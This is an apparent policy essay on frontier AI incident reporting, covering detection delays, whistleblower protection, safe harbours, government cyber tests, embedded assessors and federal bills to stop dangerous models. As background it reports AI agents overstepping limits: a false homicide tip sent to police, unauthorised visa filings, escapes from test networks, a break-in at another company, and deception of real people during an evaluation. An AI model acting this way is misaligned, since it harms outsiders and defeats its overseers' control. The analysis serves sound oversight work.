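The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

| | Event | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told those affected | Event to detection | Detection to notice |
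|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| First visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | About four to five months | Roughly one to two weeks |
| Other 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October | About one to two months | Roughly one to two weeks |

Reporting deadlines affect only the last column. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to the tip, the police would have heard 75 days after the event instead of 81. If Anthropic had reviewed its transcripts weekly and still taken nine days to report, the police would have heard within 16 days. So for incidents like these, a rule about how often developers must check their records would reduce the delay far more than a shorter deadline would.

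Nobody was hurt, and the state laws would very probably not have required a report of either case. The police did not know that an AI model had written the tip, and might never have found out. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore a fairly strong example of voluntary candour. Anthropic also told the White House and has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

The company's reasons for being so open are less clear. It had promised to publish more about its models' behaviour, and it was already under scrutiny for the earlier break-ins. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made hiding bad news from investors a legal risk. A developer without those pressures might have kept quiet.

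Anthropic's openness also had limits. It didn't name the organisations involved and limited the detail it gave, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" is Anthropic's own. After the company disclosed more serious break-ins in July, members of Congress asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic's reply didn't address the question. Developers can therefore report a model's behaviour in detail while saying little about their own staff's failure to notice it.

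After Anthropic came forward, the Super Intelligence Force issued a warning in October that called the use of government systems "fraudulent". Some developers may have concluded that they should report faster, but others may have become less willing to report because the company in trouble was the one that had done so.

### Making silence cost more

Governments can encourage candour by making it riskier to hide an incident or less damaging to report one. Fines increase the penalty for hiding an incident, and whistleblower protection makes discovery more likely. Confidentiality and safe harbours, which limit the penalties for a company that reports promptly and fully, reduce the harm a company faces from reporting. The table applies these measures to the earlier example, using invented figures for their effects. A hidden incident still costs the company $10 million if it comes out.

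| | Chance of discovery | Cost of reporting | Extra loss needed to make silence the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | $10 million | $40 million |
| Whistleblower protection | 50% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Confidentiality and a safe harbour | 20% | $3 million | $5 million |
| All of these | 50% | $3 million | None |

California's maximum fine of $1 million isn't enough by itself in any of the first three rows. Europe's much higher maximum would be enough in all three for a large company, if the Commission were willing to impose it. But a fine for failing to report only deters companies from hiding events that the law requires them to report, and American law has required very little.

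Fines on companies also fall on shareholders, who usually don't decide what to report. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged a $100,000 payment to the hackers and hid the theft from federal investigators, who were already looking into an earlier breach. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime, and he received three years' probation. The prospect of a criminal record probably does more to deter an executive from concealment than a fine of 0.2 percent of the company's revenue. But it may also lead staff to avoid putting worrying observations in writing.

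Whistleblower protection matters more for frontier AI than for aviation or medicine, because employees may be the only witnesses. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Suppose an engineer on another team had discovered the visa applications and her managers had told her to forget them. She wouldn't clearly qualify, because she doesn't work on those risks and 20 incomplete forms are far less serious than a catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law might protect her if she reasonably believed that submitting the forms was illegal.

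Even with protection from dismissal, an employee has little to gain by reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Thirty percent of California's largest fine would be $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI researcher's annual pay. Employees also can't report a problem that nobody has noticed. During the 72 days before Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip, perhaps nobody at the company could have reported it.

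### Making a report cost less

Hoefer notes that the details that make an incident report useful are the same ones a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor wants to establish. The state laws keep such reports from the public, but not from officials who might punish the company. Illinois sends them to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties under the act. Pilots distrusted a similar arrangement in 1975.

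Keeping reports confidential can also hide risks from the people who use a product. The FDA used to let some manufacturers file summaries of device problems that the public couldn't see. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the public database showed 84 injuries and malfunctions from surgical staplers for 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked the public figures would have badly underestimated the risk. The FDA ended the programme that year and released the data. Similarly, a hospital could choose a frontier AI agent without knowing that the government has received several confidential reports about it. Officials could reduce this danger by publishing the fault and the fix soon after the developer has dealt with it, even if they leave out how to exploit it.

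Safe harbours directly reduce the risk that developers will be punished for what they report. GovAI recommends trying them, and the federal AI Incident Reporting Act would bar most use of a report against the company that filed it. In November 2026 the White House moved toward similar protections without waiting for Congress.

Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that task force officials told agencies at a meeting on 12 November that their standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. The officials urged the agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. The account comes from an unnamed administration official because the meeting was closed to the public.

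This was a sharp change from a month earlier, when the same task force had threatened developers that reported late, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) had described an administration that embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. The two positions could be consistent if officials punished developers that didn't report and were lenient with those that reported promptly, but a company would need to see that in writing before relying on it.

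The measure also removes only some of developers' reasons not to report. It is a recommendation, so an agency can ignore it. It concerns federal regulators, but the lawsuits against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in came from California's attorney general and an AI safety group. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. If the limits lapse after a year, a company that reports in October 2027 may wonder how an agency will use the report that December.

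The main objection to limiting liability is that it could excuse negligence. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $2 million and cuts the chance of a serious incident from 10 percent to 2 percent. If every incident led to a $50 million fine, the precaution would save $4 million in expected fines, and the developer would take it. If developers that reported promptly paid only $10 million, the precaution would save $800,000, and a developer that cared only about fines would skip it.

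That calculation assumes that regulators learn of every incident. If they discover only a fifth of the incidents that companies hide, the expected fine for a hidden incident is also $10 million, and the developer has no more reason to be careful than it would with the safe harbour. So the objection is strong for incidents that regulators would have learned of anyway, such as a break-in that the target notices. It is much weaker for an escape that stays inside the company's own network, where the threat of punishment does little except discourage reporting.

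A safe harbour for frontier AI could sensibly borrow aviation's limits, covering honest mistakes but not crimes, recklessness or repeated failures, and leaving victims free to seek compensation. The ten-day deadline would need more care. A pilot normally knows at once that something has gone wrong, but Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip and then told the police on the ninth day. If the ten days ran from discovery, Anthropic would have qualified for protection however rarely it checked its records. A developer should therefore have to show that it was searching its agents' logs regularly before it can claim leniency for prompt reporting.

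## Whether governments can check and use what they receive

An authority that has only a developer's own reports can't tell why the developer filed no incident reports for a year. The developer may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, or noticed them and kept quiet.

Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a developer had a serious incident this year, and that developers find and report 40 percent of such incidents. A year without a report should lower the officials' estimate only from 50 percent to about 38 percent. If they also have a check of their own that would catch 70 percent of incidents, and it finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 15 percent. (This assumes that the check doesn't tend to miss the same incidents as the company.)

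SB 53 provides few ways to verify what companies report, though Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a "trust but verify" law. An authority can get a second source of information by testing a company's models, relying on outsiders who work inside the company, or demanding its records.

### What a government test adds

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that it designed in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations defend their computers. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.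 Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

OpenAI had already given both models its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical". The test confirmed the danger using people with no stake in selling the models and a network that OpenAI hadn't designed. It also showed officials that the median cost of a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which many criminals could afford. Officials could also see how quickly abilities had improved, because in April the institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to beat a much easier network. Even so, the institute admitted that the speed of progress had caught it off guard, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

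The result quickly reached people who could use it. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) the same day, telling organisations that their risks had changed. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing security patches within hours.

The test doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the models, because the institute ran them with their safeguards off. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The test also couldn't have shown whether OpenAI's agents had attacked a supplier the week before.

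Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* makes a broader version of this objection to American plans for testing before release. The research institute wants oversight at every stage of development and use, and points out that the federal testing centre, CAISSI, has itself called monitoring after release "a crucial practice". That is right, but it supports adding other checks to testing before release, not replacing it, since nobody can monitor the public use of a model before its release.

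Government testers can also cause incidents. RANE's *AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions during a cyber evaluation run by Britain's AI Security Institute and tried to deceive real people in outside organisations. The institute published a technical report on the episode on 4 August, and in October it described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained. A tester that runs dangerous models with their safeguards off should probably have the same duty to report incidents as a developer.

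American testing is harder to assess because much of it is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard for advanced hacking ability and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assess the standards first. Those centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The extra step would take time, though, and the government has at most 30 days with each model.

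CAISSI's partners publish some of their work. In October Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released a test called DualChem to help agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from the company's partnership with the centre. Outsiders can examine a published test for errors, but developers can train their models to do well or badly on it. Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so Scale isn't fully independent of the developers whose models have to pass its tests.

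### Assessors inside the companies

An assessor who works inside a company can see things that tests of a model would not show, such as an alert that staff dismissed or a safety test they never ran. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organisations.

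| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Can the company block a report? | No | No, but it can ask for a delay |
| What can it remove? | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

METR's formal terms at Anthropic look stronger than those in OpenAI's arrangement. An agreed scope can exclude the most awkward subject, as when METR and Redwood studied the Hugging Face breach without examining how well OpenAI had responded. "Confidential information" could cover almost anything inside a company, whereas Anthropic's narrow right to redact gives METR grounds to object. But Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's arrangement includes four organisations,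 and one may notice what another has missed.

METR's presence at both companies is useful because its staff can notice when one developer skips a check that the other finds essential, if their agreements let them use what they know. It also means a blind spot at METR could affect the oversight of two of the leading developers. Few organisations could take its place.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank examiner works for the government, which can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't remove the examiner. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors, and both arrangements rest on agreements rather than law. An assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even with a contract that guarantees the right to publish.

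Under these arrangements, government officials read the same redacted report as everyone else unless the assessor has a separate agreement to brief them. ARI's examination scheme would avoid this by making the examiners answer to a regulator. A smaller change would be to let embedded assessors send their full findings to a government body, with legal protection if the company objected.

### The power to demand records

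Tests and embedded assessors mostly depend on the developer's consent, but a legal demand for records doesn't. Such a demand is also the best way to reconstruct what people knew and when. For example, if a company reports that it discovered an escape on 18 July, its internal messages can show whether somebody warned about it in June.

The European Commission has the broadest powers of this kind. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to provide documents. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that sends the Commission a vague incident report can therefore expect follow-up questions, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in autumn 2026.

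Cal OES has no such express power, and California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI only after the Hugging Face breach became public. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities often won't know which details they need until after a serious event, so they should have the power to investigate as well as to receive reports. Outside auditors could then do much of the fact-finding, which would help an agency with few specialists.

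An investigator still has to know what to ask for. If an official had demanded all of Anthropic's records of unauthorised actions by its models in August 2026, the company couldn't have included the false homicide tip in Philadelphia, because it didn't find the tip until late September. A demand for every transcript would have covered the tip, but someone would have had to search a vast number of harmless transcripts to find it. So this power works best once a test, a whistleblower or a victim has given officials a reason to look at a particular week or model.

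### Who opens the report

In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is best known for its work on wildfires, earthquakes and the emergency telephone system. Cal OES runs its AI portal through its Cybersecurity Integration Center. The governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for this work, in an office with 1,914 positions and a $3 billion budget, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

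The governor also asked for about $2.2 million a year and eight positions for the state's Department of Justice to implement SB 53, four times as many positions as for receiving the reports. The final amounts may differ, because these were proposals from the start of the year and committee staff recommended deciding on them later. Because of late amendments to SB 53, the fiscal analysis legislators had during the bill's passage left out the costs to Cal OES.

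Two people may be enough for now, with about 3,600 working hours a year between them. If five large developers each file four internal-use summaries, and each takes 40 hours to read carefully, that is 800 hours. The 509 incident reports in the earlier example of a wider law would take about 1,000 more. That leaves enough time to spend a full week on each of 45 reports.

But the same two people may also have to maintain the portal, sort through messages from the public and write the annual summary. The budget request covers setting up ways to submit reports, and doesn't mention analysing them. Expertise matters at least as much as staff time. A summary stating that a model "showed limited ability to evade monitoring" could be reassuring or alarming, depending on how the company tested it, and a reader who has never run such a test will struggle to tell which. Cal OES has hired at least one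 specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie guide to SB 53.

New York is building an office specifically for the job. DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) sits within the Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Marc Gilman, the deputy director, is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company. That background suits writing rules and handling confidential filings, but the office will also need people who can read test results.

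DIGIT has a bigger job than its Californian counterpart. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) lists the office's duties as evaluating large developers, monitoring compliance and publishing annual reports. The law also gives the department broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department may be able to use these powers to require fuller reports. Developers' fees will partly cover the office's budget, but neither the size of that budget nor the eventual number of staff seems to be public.

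The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An earlier version of the law would have let the attorney general see developers' unredacted safety plans. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version sends safety reports to the new office instead. This partly separates the people who read a report from the people who might sue over it, which should make developers more candid.

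By early December 2026, neither state had published a count of the reports it had received, so nobody outside government could tell how many incident reports, if any, Cal OES had received or whether every large developer had filed its quarterly summaries. California could publish those numbers every three months without revealing anything about a particular model.

### Sending reports across borders

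An incident at a Californian company can matter more to the US or Australian government than to California's, so officials need to be able to pass reports on. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the state send incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". It does not name foreign governments, and "state agencies" most naturally means California's own.

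The permission also doesn't mention the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of these assessments. They point out that states lack the resources and expertise to deal with national security threats, and that a company that has written a report has already done most of the work. If a summary showed that a model had started hiding its work from its developer, the federal government might need to know more urgently than any state.

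Some sharing may be possible without changing the law. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York exchange confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that already exists for financial regulation. This makes sensible use of the department that New York chose to house DIGIT. But officials in other states would still need permission to share their own reports in return.

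Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary, if they have a confidentiality arrangement that protects it adequately. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for American officials to benefit from the more detailed European reports. However, the wording may cause trouble because the article refers to "regulatory authorities", and CAISI is a testing centre with no regulatory power. The Commission would have to interpret the phrase broadly or deal with another American agency.

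The United States and China have less trust to build on. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September. The channel could be very valuable if, for example, an American company's AI agent escaped and began attacking Chinese hospitals, and Chinese officials had only hours to decide whether the attack was deliberate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately about certain nuclear accidents for much the same reason.

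A channel works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. American officials can also share only what they know. Without a federal law requiring developers to report, those officials might first hear of the escaped agent from the Chinese government.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November 2026, commits its signatories to sharing alerts about serious incidents. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Since two of the leading developers did, Canadian or French officials could still get warnings they wouldn't otherwise receive. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group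 says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines, so officials would have little recourse if an alert arrived a month late.

### What to keep secret

SB 53 would originally have required developers to publish risk assessments for models they use internally. Amendments replaced this with confidential summaries for Cal OES, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The public therefore learns least about these models, which outsiders have no other way to examine.

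Some secrecy is needed to keep unfixed flaws from attackers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a government may want to keep rivals unsure what its country's best models can do while it works out how to respond. CSET suggests that a federal body receive sensitive reports and pass each one to an agency that can act on it.

CSET also sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive information. People outside government can't respond to risks they don't know about, and too much secrecy could make other countries suspect the worst. The Hugging Face breach supports the first point. According to Arnold and Llerena, academics, critics and employees of rival developers examined the public facts within days and asked many of the questions investigators would need to answer. An office with two staff can't match that, and it would be a mistake to lose this free expertise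 to protect details no attacker could use.

The British institute's December report is a good example of what to publish. It included how often the models succeeded, what an attack cost and how the test was unrealistic, and those facts seem unlikely to help anyone break into a real company. The institute could share any dangerous technical details only with the NCSC and the developer.

American officials have kept even their procedures secret. The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), but had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration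 in September, but officials later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

De Mooy's case for publishing the rules while keeping the test methods secret applies here too. When a model passes a review under unpublished rules, the public has to trust the government much as the government has to trust a developer's own report.

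## Whether collecting information leads to further oversight in time

Supporters of staged oversight expect a government to write rules once it has learned enough from reports. The first American attempt ended before anyone could find out whether this would happen.

### Fifteen months of federal reporting

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Congress had passed no law on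 frontier AI, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950.

Companies did send information. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to compel the developers of the most powerful systems to report to Commerce, especially on safety tests. The department also ran a pilot survey that year. The government seems never to have published the answers, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything the companies hadn't already announced. There may have been few test results to report, since Epoch AI estimates that the first three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations all came out after the order ended.

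In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to say whether they had carried out a training run above the threshold or acquired a very large cluster, or planned to do either within six months, and then answer the department's questions within 30 days. Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the rule never became final.

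The reports did not lead to a safety rule. In January 2025, Commerce restricted exports of the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it did so under export-control law, and nothing public links the restriction to the surveys. In May, the new administration said it would not enforce the restriction.

This trial was too short to show whether collecting information leads to rules. More than ten of the fifteen months had passed before Commerce proposed regular reporting. But it shows how easily a reporting system can disappear when it depends on a president's order. The voluntary testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the federal testing centre in 2024 outlasted the mandatory reports, and CSIS notes that the centre has since reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The state laws also kept the order's computing threshold.

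### From California to Illinois

State legislators tried twice to require more than disclosure before they succeeded. According to CSIS, New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluation of models, but its sponsors removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois kept its audit requirement in 2026. Stronger oversight did follow disclosure, then, but in a different state, and the audits don't start until 2028.

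The reports California received probably had little influence on Illinois's SB 315. California's law had been in force for only six months when Illinois's governor signed the bill, and California had published nothing from the reports. Illinois could copy California's wording, which made the bill easier to write, but its legislators had no public record of incidents to learn from.

Information that a company chose to publish had a clearer effect. CSIS writes that the White House became much more concerned about frontier AI after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the software flaws the model could find. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order under which models would be released "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June was voluntary, but one worrying test result had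 still moved an administration that opposed regulation partway toward oversight in about two months.

The European Union took a more reliable route by approving both stages in one law. The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date on which the Commission would gain enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and it gained them that day without needing another vote. In the United States, Congress came close to blocking both stages at the state level in 2025, when it considered and then dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

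### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put reporting, audits and the power to stop a model into one federal law. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, though they had been working from a June draft. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says Congress must ensure regulation "keeps pace without undermining American innovation".

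The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Who belongs | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report with each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
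| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

A company has to pass both financial tests to move up a tier, so one that had spent $3 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

A large developer would need a current statement on the federal register to develop, release or run a frontier model. The statement would identify the company, its offices, its main owners and the people officials should call, and Commerce would publish a list of the companies that had filed. The fine for not filing would be $10,000 a day. The register would collect less than the registry Toner and Fist proposed in 2023, because it would record companies but not the computation, data and test results of each model.

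The bill's definition of a critical safety incident fixes the main gap in the state laws. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but agents that escape from an isolated network and break into another company would very probably qualify. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. In the Hugging Face case, counting from 18 July would put the deadline on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway. If the alert of 27 June had been enough to start the 72 hours, the report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the attack.

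A report could be nearly as short as a California one, though Commerce could require more by regulation. Any frontier developer that failed to report could be fined up to $1 million a day, whereas the state laws fine only large developers.

The yearly audit checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. For the very largest companies, the licensed verifier must also judge, at least every six months, whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. This partly answers Khan's objection that a company with a weak framework could pass an audit. But the standard will be hard to apply. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about how much medical research would have to speed up to justify a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic.

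These checks would also take time. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have until 30 June to write the rules for frameworks and verifiers, and the first audits would be due in January 2028. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after Commerce licensed the first one able to take on a client. If Commerce granted that license in October 2027, some developers might not have a verifier until October 2028. The bill's fees cover only the register, and the bill provides no other money for the new office.

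The limits on state law have no such delay. States could no longer adopt or enforce laws that put "new substantive obligations" on developers covering catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate the companies that use AI, and apply laws that don't single out developers. Their attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports and could sue over violations.

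But Commerce would have 180 days to open a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. If an agent escaped in the second month, the state duty to report might have ended before the federal one was in operation. Khan warned about this gap, which Congress could close with one sentence keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.

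### Two ways to stop a model

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) report that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it makes a dangerous model harder to block. Both bills allow a model to be blocked only if it poses an imminent risk on the scale of California's definition of catastrophic risk.

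| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| When it takes effect | When the developer receives the order | When the court grants it |
| The court's role | Can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question itself, without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators |
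| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from Commerce | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Later changes to standards | Commerce can update them | Only Congress can |

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027 because a model is helping attackers shut down hospitals. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time. The developer then has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. The order lapses by 15 April unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days at a time. Courts can hear constitutional objections to a provisional order, but they can't review it on other grounds until there is a final order. A mistaken order could therefore keep a safe model offline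 for about six weeks.

Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available while Commerce gathered evidence and argued its case. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, and that such a substantial power needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and points out that in a workplace case a judge can grant a temporary order before the employer is told. A similar clause in Anthropic's draft would remove much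 of the difference between the bills. Without one, the FRONTIER Act is better suited to emergencies, because a wrongful suspension of a model can be reversed, unlike the theft of hospital records.

Both bills would also limit the rest of the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act itself. That would probably prevent another order like the Fable 5 one if officials cited such a risk, but they might avoid the clause by citing another reason, such as foreign access to the model. Hashim writes that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on these grounds, but considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

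Neither bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and no committee appears to have voted on it since. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. No member of Congress had introduced Anthropic's draft. The company has promised to rewrite the part on state laws and says it is open to reconsidering the level of risk that would justify a stop.

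### Models that change faster than laws

Amodei complained in June that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. Four years earlier, models could barely write a coherent line of code, and by June they were writing more than half of the code the leading developers used. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

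Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, so the exact numbers call for some caution, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

Over the same six months, Illinois passed a law under which audits begin in 2028, and a bill introduced in Congress stayed in committee. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed the year before, had not yet taken effect.

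One conclusion is that waiting has become riskier. If AI does more of the work of building AI, each month spent collecting reports covers a larger change in what models can do, and the chance of serious harm during collection rises. In the earlier worked example, a higher chance of harm during collection made immediate rules the better choice. By autumn, Amodei no longer thought better precautions would be enough by themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must also slow the improvement of their models so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up.

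The same speed makes fixed rules go out of date sooner. California's definition of a critical safety incident had been in force for just over seven months when a state official testified that the Hugging Face breach fell outside it. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because Commerce could raise the Act's computing threshold but never lower it. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a company could develop it without having to report it to the government.

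Anthropic's draft would become outdated sooner, since Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding the states should at least create a federal system that "can evolve in time".

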